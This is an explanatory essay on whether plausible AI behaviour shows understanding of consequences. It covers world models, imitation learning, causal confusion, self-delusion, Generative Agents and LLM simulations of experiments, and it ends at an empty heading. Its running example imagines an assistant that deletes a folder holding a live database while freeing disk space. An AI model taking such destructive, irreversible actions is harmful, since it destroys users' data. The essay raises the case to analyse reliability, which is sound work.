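# Whether plausible behaviour shows that a system understands the consequences of its actions

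## The question and the argument behind it

Language models now run commands on people's computers, simulated characters go about their day in simulated towns, and robots pick up and sort objects. Much of this behaviour looks right to a person watching it, but researchers disagree about how far that shows that the system understands the consequences of its actions. On one view, a system understands consequences only if it can predict them, and it is a proper agent only if it uses those predictions to choose what to do. On the opposing view, no system could behave well across a wide enough range of situations without having learned to predict outcomes.

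Both sides start from plausible behaviour, meaning behaviour that observers would accept as normal for the situation or that matches the statistics of behaviour recorded in similar situations. This definition does not specify how the system produces the behaviour.

### Two ways to produce an action

A system can go straight from a situation to an action, as when a car brakes at a red light. It can also search, which means predicting the outcomes of several possible actions and picking the one whose predicted outcome best meets its goal.

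A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns its situation, and its goal if it has one, into an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the task g and the history h of what the system has seen and done. Predicting an outcome requires a different quantity, p(o | h, a), the probability that the system will next observe o if it takes action a after history h. A *world model* makes this kind of prediction, giving the next state of an environment, or its probability, for each state and action. (Many people use the term more loosely, to include, for example, video generators that continue a scene without taking any action as input.) *Planning* means choosing an action by comparing the predicted outcomes of several candidates.

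Viewed from outside, a planner also has a policy, since it takes in situations and produces actions. A list of those inputs and outputs may not show whether the system predicted anything before it acted, which is much of why the subject is difficult.

The common training methods differ in how they use the outcomes of actions. Language models are first trained by *next-token prediction*, which adjusts the model to give high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *Imitation learning* applies the same method to actions, raising the probability that the policy gives to what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. The training score measures agreement with the demonstrator, not how the action turned out. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts for itself and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did, and training makes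 rewarded actions more likely. Outcomes therefore shape the policy, but the policy need not predict them. According to Zhu, model-free methods learn a policy or a set of values directly from experience, while model-based methods also learn or use a predictive model.

### The folder on the full disk

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space and someone tells an assistant program to free some. The assistant finds a 40-gigabyte folder named "old_backup".

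One version of the assistant maps situations to actions. It learned from records of human administrators, who usually deleted folders with names like "old_backup" when they needed space, so it deletes that folder. Another version predicts the outcome of each option. It predicts that deleting "old_backup" would free 40 gigabytes without removing files that any running program uses, that deleting the customer archive would free as much space but lose the archive, and that doing nothing would let the disk fill up. It therefore deletes "old_backup" too, and its log is identical to the first version's.

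Suppose instead that, a month earlier, somebody moved the live database's files into "old_backup" and left a link in the old location, so the running database reads and writes inside that folder. The folder's name, its size and the request are all unchanged. An assistant that relies on the name and the request deletes the folder. The outcome predictor now predicts that deletion would free 40 gigabytes but leave the database without its files, so it leaves the folder alone or asks.

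The predictor does better only if its model includes the link. Otherwise it predicts no harm and deletes the database too. The situation-to-action mapping can also avoid the deletion if the link is among its inputs and the records include administrators who looked for links and held back. The two assistants then act alike until some other change alters the consequences but not the cues the mapping relies on. An observer who sees them work only on ordinary servers cannot tell them apart.

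### Seeing an action and doing it

Records of what people did can mislead in a second way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, where each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's record correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize, so P(prize | a) = 1, where a is the expert's choice of box.

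Then the model has to choose for itself without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in whichever box it picked. The right answer is one half, because a choice is evidence of where the prize is only if the chooser knows something about its location. Statisticians call an action that someone sets from outside or by their own choice an *intervention*, and write it do(a). Averaging over the two arrangements gives P(prize | do(a)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

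The folder case has the same structure. Suppose half of all folders with names like "old_backup" are still in use, and administrators know which ones are unused and delete only those. In their records, deletion never does damage. An assistant that deletes such folders without checking would do damage half the time, and it could not learn that rate from the records even if it remembered them perfectly.

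According to Ortega and colleagues, models of sequences can avoid this error. The two calculations agree when the model sees everything the expert saw. When it does not, training can teach a system to treat its own actions as interventions, but this requires knowledge of what caused what, which cannot be learned from the frequencies in the records alone.

### The argument

With these terms the argument is short.

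1. A system can produce plausible behaviour without representing the outcomes of its actions.
2. To understand the consequences of an action, a system must be able to predict what the action would cause.

So plausible behaviour alone does not show that a system understands the consequences of what it does.

3. A real or reliable agent must choose its actions by such predictions.

So a generator of plausible behaviour is not, just by being one, a real or reliable agent.

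Both conclusions leave open whether any particular system understands the consequences of its actions. The folder-deleting assistant might or might not, and the deletion does not settle which. Concluding that language models lack this understanding requires a further factual premise, that they do not predict what their actions would cause. The phrase "real or reliable" also combines a conceptual claim, that a system does not deserve the word "agent", with a testable engineering claim, that it will eventually delete the database.

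Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made a version of the argument through 2026. In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) describes two ways to build an "agentic" system, meaning one that carries out actions. The first predicts an action from a state and has "no way to imagine the effect of actions"; LeCun includes today's agents based on language models in this class. The second uses a world model to predict consequences and searches for actions that accomplish the task. He defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail. In an interview with Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on the hand. One can predict that the pen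 will fall when let go, but not in which direction.

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun said almost no current agentic system can predict the outcome of its actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. He told Gamble that predicting consequences is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable", so his version of premise 3 is a claim about engineering. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said language models work well because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. The example of the server with the full disk is uncomfortably close to that exception, since a command to a computer has exact and documented effects. LeCun's own examples are mostly physical, such as clearing a dinner table or learning to drive in twenty hours.

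LeCun has a stake in the answer because he is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that builds systems around world models and has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University. This does not affect whether the premises are true, but his claim about what current systems cannot do needs evidence from people who are not selling an alternative.

### The claim on the other side

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, took the opposite view, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token. He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things shape the statistics of what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well enough must have captured something of those causes. He concluded that such a model could also extrapolate to what a person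 wiser than anyone in its training data would do.

Applied to the server, the claim is that the world's text includes manuals, administrators' explanations of why they left a folder alone, and forum posts by people who deleted the wrong one, as well as records of successful deletions. To assign the right probability to the next line of such text, a model would need some internal representation of links and what depends on them. On this view, very good prediction requires a model of outcomes, even if merely plausible output may not.

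Zhu gives a more technical reason to take the idea seriously. If an episode of behaviour is written as a sequence of alternating observations and actions, next-token training can teach one network both a policy, which predicts the next action from what came before, and a world model, which predicts the next observation given the action. Zhu cautions that a network may predict plausible sequences without learning accurately what actions do, especially under unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of time.

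The example of the boxes shows why the caution is needed, since a model can predict the expert's record without error and still be wrong about its own choice. Sutskever's claim therefore depends heavily on what counts as "well enough" and on how varied the data are. He has since sounded less sure of the models themselves. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he said that inadequate generalisation might explain why they do better on tests than in real use.

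### What the two sides dispute

Hardly anyone denies that some systems, such as thermostats, behave plausibly without representing outcomes. The dispute over premise 1 is about whether any system could sustain behaviour as good and as varied as that of current language models without a model of outcomes. Theorists have tried to prove that sufficiently general agents must contain world models. If such a proof succeeds, premise 1 can hold only for narrow or mediocre behaviour.

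Premise 2 depends on what counts as predicting. In September 2025, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that a model can forecast a user's reply if asked. Sutton did not accept this as a prediction "in the substantive sense", because an unexpected reply would not surprise the model or change it. He required a prediction to be something the system corrects when it turns out wrong, whereas Patel was content with a good forecast, so a model could meet Patel's standard without meeting Sutton's. (Sutton, too, now has a company built on his alternative, Oak Lab, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* notes.) In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel conceded that nobody trains language models specifically to model how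 their actions will affect the world. But he thought that denying them the term "world model" for that reason defined the term by how such a model comes about and ignored what it can do. He also pointed out that current models get a good deal of reinforcement learning on top of imitation, so an argument against pure imitators does not fully apply to them.

One can also ask for more than LeCun's definition requires. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a November preprint by Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku about a boat that an unknown current pushes off course. They prove that a world model trained only on what happened cannot by itself determine where the boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current, however much data is used. The actual outcome must also be supplied as a clue to the current. If understanding consequences includes telling a bad decision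 from bad luck, ordinary prediction of the next state is too weak a test.

The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. *Agima*, the system in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), uses one model both to propose actions and to imagine their results. When it received a real observation only once every five actions, it reached 40% success, against 2% for an action-only planner built from the same base model. Looking ahead greatly improved this system's results, but tests of one system don't show that all agents need to do it. Some robots also plan with learned models. Zhu, however, describes Fast-WAM, a model that learned to predict future video frames together with actions but produces actions without predicting frames when in use. It does about as well as systems that predict both. If that result holds more widely, a system might need to have learned what its actions cause without needing to consult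 that knowledge each time it acts. A premise about how an agent *chooses* would then be too strong.

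## Judging behaviour by how believable it looks

Whether behaviour is plausible depends on who is judging it, or on which records it is compared with. If an assistant deleted a folder called "old_backup", a passer-by would see nothing odd, but a colleague who had moved the live database into that folder would be horrified. Both would be watching the same action with the same consequences, but only the colleague would know what the folder contained.

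Plausibility is also different from success. A simulated shopper who gives up and closes the browser has failed to buy anything but may look entirely human, and a chess program can win with moves that no person would consider. Plausibility is also different from accuracy about real people, since a simulated shopper can do what some shopper might do without doing what the actual shopper did. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this accuracy in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* They gave language models the record of a real Amazon shopping session up to some point and asked for the shopper's next action. The best model that worked from instructions alone, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time, and a smaller model trained further on click records reached 17.26%. Both models are old by now, and exact agreement is a harsh standard because several next clicks are reasonable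 on most pages. This also means that a model can get most clicks wrong and still look believable.

### The town of Smallville

The best-known test of believability is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The researchers filled a small game town, Smallville, with 25 characters whose words and actions came from gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT. Each character began with a paragraph about its job and relationships. *Generative Agents* compares the characters to animated Disney figures and says that their behaviour does "not imply genuine agency".

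The program around the language model had three parts.

- **Memory.** The program stored everything a character observed as a list of sentences. Before the character acted, the program scored each memory for how recent it was, how important it was (the language model rated this from 1 to 10) and how relevant it was to the situation, and showed the model those with the highest scores.
- **Reflection.** Two or three times a day, the program asked the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, such as that the student Klaus was dedicated to his research, and stored them as new memories.
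- **Planning.** The model wrote a schedule for the day in five to eight pieces, then broke it down into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a schedule, the model had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

The model planned by writing one schedule that suited the character and revising it when something came up, without comparing the predicted outcomes of several candidate actions. It did predict outcomes elsewhere, because the program had it generate what would happen to an object when a character used it. After "making espresso for a customer", for example, the coffee machine went from "off" to "brewing coffee". But the model made this prediction after the character had acted, and whatever it predicted became true in the town. Such a prediction could not be wrong, so Smallville could not show whether the model could correctly predict the results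 of actions in a world it did not control.

After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the characters, asking questions such as who was running for mayor and what they would do if their breakfast were burning. One hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five answers to each of five questions from most to least believable. One answer came from the full system, three came from versions without some or all of the stored material, and one came from a crowdworker who had watched the replay and answered in the character's voice. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the one used for chess players.

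| Source of the answers | Believability score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memories, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with nothing stored. Park and colleagues meant the crowdworkers only as a check of basic competence, and they had to replace four of the 25 sets of human answers because of poor quality, so the results don't show that the system was better than people at behaving like a person. The raters judged how well an answer fitted a character's history. Memory helps with that, since a character who denies knowing an acquaintance is hard to believe, but a good answer about the burning breakfast needs little more than familiarity with what people usually say about burning breakfasts.

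The errors in the running town are more informative. Some characters walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom that had room for only one person, though dorm bathrooms usually have room for several. Others entered shops after closing time. These mistakes resemble deleting "old_backup" because the characters acted on what is usually true of things with that name. Park and colleagues proposed describing the room as a "one-person bathroom", which would correct the misleading name but leave the characters just as dependent on such cues.

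Interviews could also hide failures. One character set out to hold a Valentine's Day party, and twelve others heard about it, but only five came. Four of the seven who stayed away told the researchers they were interested in going, but they had made no plan to go. A rater who read only those answers might well have found them believable.

Many researchers have nevertheless relied on this kind of judgement. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on simulated societies and found that 15 relied on subjective believability alone. At worst, the researchers asked a language model to rate its own believability. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) accepts believability as a standard for brainstorming and prototyping, but not for exploring unknown scenarios, where the results depend on whether the simulation's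 mechanism is plausible.

### Checking simulated people against real ones

A stricter test is to change the circumstances and see whether simulated people respond as real people do. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (Xia, Kuang and Hu, 2026) compared simulated daily activities with real ones. With a language model alone, the correlation was 0.53 on normal days and 0.35 in a heatwave. Grounding the simulation in data about real behaviour raised these figures to 0.91 and 0.84.

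Experiments allow a sharper comparison because the researcher controls what changes. The *average treatment effect* is the average response with an intervention minus the average response without it. Suppose support for a policy averages 50 points out of 100 among people who saw no message and 53 among people who read one. A simulation that gives 52 for both groups looks realistic because it is off by only two points and one point, but it puts the message's effect at zero instead of three points. Effects are often small compared with the levels they change, so a small error in the levels can make the simulated effect disappear or reverse.

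In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small language models to simulate the answers of participants in an experiment. The 59,508 participants, from 62 countries, had received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. The language models' average error on individual answers was 1.07 times that of two regression models trained on human data, but their error on the treatment effects was 2.10 times that of the regression models. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

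Selecting for realism could even make estimates of an intervention's effect less accurate. Li and Ji chose among prompts by how well the simulated answers matched those of people who had received no intervention. The winning prompt, which included answers from similar respondents, increased the error in the estimated effect in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. The models did worst on what people did, as opposed to what they believed. Among the human participants, belief and action were barely related, with a correlation of 0.11. In one model's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, which overstated how closely people's actions followed their beliefs.

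The best evidence in favour of language models comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models know only what people normally say and nothing about what would change it. However, the predicted effects were systematically too large. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) likewise found that models got the direction of several effects right but did not consistently match their size.

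Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the GPT-4 predictions by comparing them with a baseline that always predicts no effect. GPT-4 matched the human result, meaning it came statistically close enough, on 58 of 156 comparisons. The baseline also matched on 42 of those 58, because the human effects there were close to zero. A model that ignored the treatments would have matched where the baseline didn't about 1.6 times by chance. GPT-4 did so 16 times, so it was responding to the treatments.

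Shao and colleagues then tested a current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on an experiment in which Americans were told that 79% of their compatriots think people in the country should try to fight global warming. The message hardly changed whether real participants intended to speak out. The model matched that result, but a prediction of no effect would have too. The message did change what real participants believed about other people's views and behaviour, by 0.351 standard deviations. The simulated participants shifted in the same direction but by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Those who had underestimated support the most moved the most, at nearly the human rate. Shao and colleagues singled out the gap in average beliefs only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. If it holds up, one correction factor won't fix every simulation, since GPT-4 tended to exaggerate effects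 and Sonnet 5.5 understated this one.

A model may also predict an effect that its own simulated people fail to produce. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models which way the intervention in each of 30 classic social experiments would push the result. They then had the models play the participants and measured what happened. On a score for getting the direction right, the best model reached 0.847 when asked and 0.453 when it acted the experiment out.

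Zheng and colleagues use a small game to show how realistic individual actions can together produce the wrong effect. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, and then choose again. The first player always repeats their first choice. The second player does too, unless the experimenter reveals what the first player chose. A human second player then copies the first player's choice, while a simulated one picks the opposite. Every player still picks 1 half the time in every round, so the simulated averages match the human ones. Yet revealing the choice raises the chance that the players agree from ½ to 1 among humans and lowers it from ½ to 0 in the simulation.

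The low score for acting out means that someone who only watched the simulation would have underestimated what the model could predict. Behaviour can also lead an observer to overestimate this. The score does not mean that the simulated participants failed to foresee the result, since real participants need not foresee it either.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no test of conversation, however good, could establish intelligence. He first dismissed human judges as too easy to fool. His example was Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that looked for words such as "father" and returned stock replies. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, that we can define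 a sensible reply without relying on judges, and described a machine that would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed for an hour.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible. To decide what is sensible, they might work out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three, and so on. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board.

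The same argument applies to understanding consequences. Any finite record of behaviour is a list of situations and responses, and a lookup table with the same entries would reproduce it without containing any prediction of what the responses lead to. A longer record would only require a longer table, so no finite record can by itself rule out a table. Block's machine strengthens the point because its table also covers every question the interrogator could have asked but didn't.

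Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objected that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. One would naturally look for a failure after the hour-long test, when the machine's table runs out. Block answers that the programmers could in principle have prepared for a test of any given length.

The more damaging reply is that the table would be too large to build. A table is easy to write after a conversation, but one written beforehand must cover everything the interrogator might say. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real table would have to omit almost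 all of them, and it would fail on those it omitted. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give you 13 × 12. A system that keeps succeeding on new cases is therefore not looking up whole answers.

That inference requires new cases, which are hard to guarantee for models trained on so much text. Sonnet 5.5 recognised the global-warming experiment in all 20 of Shao and colleagues' checks, although it did not reproduce the published 79% when they asked for it directly. With that caution, the size argument fits a more modest view of behavioural tests, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* attributes to the philosopher James Moor. Moor treats success in a rigorous conversation test as good evidence of intelligence rather than a definition of it. Someone who takes this view can trust the test in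 ordinary cases and still change their mind about a machine if they find a lookup table inside it.

Premise 1, that a system can produce plausible behaviour without representing the outcomes of its actions, therefore still holds as a claim about logical possibility. Block's machine gives almost no reason to believe it of systems that behave well across a wide range of situations, because none of them could be such a lookup table. But ruling out the table does not show that a system predicts outcomes. Someone who has learned long multiplication can work out 13 × 12 without having stored the answer or predicting the consequences of any action. Similarly, an assistant might learn a compact rule about folder names, sizes and links that works on thousands of servers it has never seen.

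## Learning to act by imitation

The simplest way to get a rule for acting out of recorded behaviour is *behaviour cloning*, the basic form of imitation learning. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and video games. It works like this:

1. A demonstrator performs the task many times. A recording pairs each state, meaning what there was to see at that moment, with the action the demonstrator took.
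2. An engineer chooses a family of candidate policies, such as all the possible settings of one neural network.
3. Training searches the family for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions. In the simplest version, the score is the share of recorded steps at which the policy and the demonstrator disagree.
4. The policy acts on its own, and each action affects which state it sees next.

The score in step 3 covers only states that the demonstrator reached. In step 4 the states depend on the policy's own actions.

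The recording also leaves out the demonstrator's reasons. Suppose a driver brakes because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. The recording holds only a picture and the word "brake", which fit many rules, including "brake for pedestrians", "brake near zebra crossings" and "brake when the car is already slowing down". Cloning can learn the right rule. If the demonstrator chose actions by considering their consequences, predicting those consequences might be the best way to match the demonstrator. But a policy that does this gets the same score as one that reaches the same answers on the recorded states in some other way.

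### Small errors that add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied how a clone that is nearly perfect on the recorded states performs once it starts to act. They proved that if the clone disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of steps, measured on the demonstrator's states, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, then its expected total loss over a task of T steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε.

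With an error rate ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 bad steps. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected number would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The worst case is higher because ε is an average over the whole run, so all the errors can fall on the first step. The clone then gets that step wrong in one run out of ten. If the mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went, and it does everything wrong from then on, all 100 steps in those runs are bad, for an average of 10 per run. If the errors are spread evenly over the run and the clone never recovers from one, the average is about 5.

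The harm a mistake does therefore depends largely on whether it can be undone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the error rate on states that the policy itself reaches. If an expert driver needs three steps to bring a drifting car back into its lane, u is about 3 and the bound falls from 10 to 0.3. If a single action can ruin the whole run, as deleting a live database might, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

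Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger to get a low error rate on the states the policy itself reaches. It trains a first policy on demonstrations, lets that policy act, and records what the expert would have done in each state it reached. It adds the expert's choices to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. The resulting policy has learned what to do in more situations, including those that follow its own mistakes, without having to predict any outcomes. This is some evidence against the claim that a reliable agent must choose by predicting outcomes, although DAgger needs an expert to be available to say what to do in the unfamiliar states.

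Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning from recordings alone can also avoid the quadratic growth. Their argument counts whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose an expert always does the same thing in the same state, and there are 1,000 recorded runs and a million candidate policies, including the expert's own. Training discards every candidate that disagrees with the expert anywhere in the recordings. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in 5% of runs has almost no chance of agreeing with all 1,000. Even with a million candidates, we can be 99% sure that every remaining one departs from the expert in at most 1.8% of runs, whether the runs last 100 steps or 10,000. Since a bad run can lose at most T steps, the expected loss grows in proportion to T, not T².

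The result requires the policy to use the same rule at every step. With a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows with the length of the task and the quadratic growth returns. If the expert acts partly at random, as people do when they write, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the total reward held to a fixed scale, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Results on text generation were similar but less clean. The researchers still expect that cloning is often unstable in practice and that interacting with an expert helps, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

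Their main results also assume that the expert's own policy is among the candidates. This is a strong assumption because it requires the expert to act only on what the imitator can see.

### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator can also fail because it sees information the demonstrator didn't use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so "brake if the light is on" predicts the recorded braking very well. The rule fails when the network drives, because the light comes on only after the car brakes, so it can never prompt the car to start braking. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians. De Haan and colleagues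 call this error *causal misidentification*; many researchers now call it causal confusion.

The car example is only an illustration, but the researchers tested the effect on five simulated tasks: driving a weak car out of a valley, controlling a hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they used the same demonstrations to train two networks that were identical except that one also received the demonstrator's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number in a corner of the screen. Both networks learned to predict the demonstrator's actions in new demonstrations almost perfectly, and in Pong the one with the extra number predicted them better. When the networks had to perform the tasks themselves, those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them.

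Wang and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in a realistic driving game, in an experiment that de Haan and colleagues discuss. Policies that could see the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than those that could not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But they drove only about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although the collision counts varied widely. Someone choosing between the policies by how closely they matched recorded human driving, a standard measure of plausible behaviour, would therefore have picked the one that drove worse.

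*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this reliance on the previous action the "copycat problem" and argues that it is widespread among imitators that see a history of observations. More demonstrations of the same kind may not fix it, since the driver's last action is a good predictor of the next one in all of them.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to intervene. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then let it act with different subsets hidden and compared the rewards. On the valley and hopping tasks, a few tens of trial runs identified the inputs that the demonstrator had actually responded to. In Pong and UpNDown, the repaired policy performed as well as one trained without the misleading number. Asking the expert what to do in selected states also helped on the two simpler tasks, but not in the Atari games.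 The method needs inputs that separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and it did worse when the researchers mixed the two together.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose the state in which the system starts and use this control to decide which inputs to hide. They don't need rewards or an expert to question. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple systems, a balancing pole and a reaching arm.

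These repairs identify what caused the demonstrator to act. A policy that brakes for pedestrians and ignores the light has the right trigger for braking, but it may still not predict what would happen if the car didn't brake.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

The opposite problem arises when the demonstrator knew something that the imitator cannot see. In the earlier example of the two boxes, the expert always opened the box with the prize. Suppose instead that the expert picks the right box 90% of the time. Before anyone chooses, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is 0.5. If the expert picks box 1, it rises to

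(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

An imitator that knows nothing about the prize picks box 1 half the time, because the expert does. If it applies the same formula to its own pick, its estimate also rises to 0.9, even though it picked at random. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the factors 0.9 and 0.1 drop out of the formula, because they describe how an informed expert chooses. That leaves 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, the correct estimate.

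The error can grow with each guess. Suppose the imitator has to pick again before any box is opened, and the expert's picks are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. With its estimate at 0.9, the imitator predicts that the expert would pick box 1 again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it will probably pick box 1 again. If it does, its estimate rises to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99, even though it started with no information and has only guessed twice.

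Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion* and simulated it with a slot machine that had several arms, one of which paid out more often than the others. They built a model of a fairly good expert who knew which arm was best, and had it imitate that expert for 20 rounds without being told which arm that was. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them. In one run it pulled the wrong arm for the last 18 rounds, although it won only five of the 20. When it counted only the payouts as evidence, it tried several arms and settled on the best one in all three runs shown. Three runs are only an illustration, but the mathematics predicts the same behaviour.

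Text generators can make this mistake whenever people wrote their training text with knowledge that the model lacks. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its input for the next word then includes a sentence naming Maxwell as the author. In text by people, such a sentence is usually good evidence of who wrote the paper, because the writer has usually seen it. The model may therefore write about Maxwell with growing confidence.

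Self-delusion differs from compounding error. As Ortega and colleagues point out, a clone that predicted the expert's actions perfectly would need DAgger much less. It would still delude itself, because the missing information isn't in the recordings, however many there are. The model doesn't need to guess, though, if it has the PDF of the research paper.

To remove the error in training, Ortega and colleagues have the imitator choose an action while an informed expert says what the expert would have done. The expert's answer corrects the imitator's policy, but the imitator's own action goes into the history. The imitator thus learns that its past choices carry no hidden information. This doesn't work with recordings alone. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the imitator opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording in which the expert opened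 box 2 doesn't show it either, because the prize was probably somewhere else that time. In 2021 they considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

Ortega still treats imitation as a basis for agency. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) describes an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of how actions and observations fit together, giving more weight to shorter ones. It updates those weights only on the world's responses, never on its own actions. Ortega proves that, under a scheme in which the agent is sometimes shown the right action and sometimes has to supply it, the agent departs greatly from the right action only finitely many times. No practical program could run this agent exactly. The design also gives considerable support to the view that agents need to predict outcomes. The agent learns what to do by imitation, but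 it does so with a world model, because every explanation it considers must predict how the world will respond to an action.

### Expecting to play like somebody else

Douglas and colleagues found a related flaw in agents built from predictive models by asking what a successful player would do next. In their example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

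A model could learn from players who choose at random. Half of these players start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more, so 1/8 of all players win that way. The other half start with a heart and half of them win, which is 1/4 of all players. Only (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3 of winners started with a diamond, so an agent that imitates winners will start with a heart two times out of three.

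The model is right about the players it saw, since a diamond is the worse start for a random player. But after starting with a diamond, the agent would always play the other two, because every winner who started that way did. It chooses its first card as though a random player would choose the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. A model can therefore predict outcomes accurately and still lead an agent to choose badly, if its predictions are about what happens when others act.

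### Training on the system's own actions

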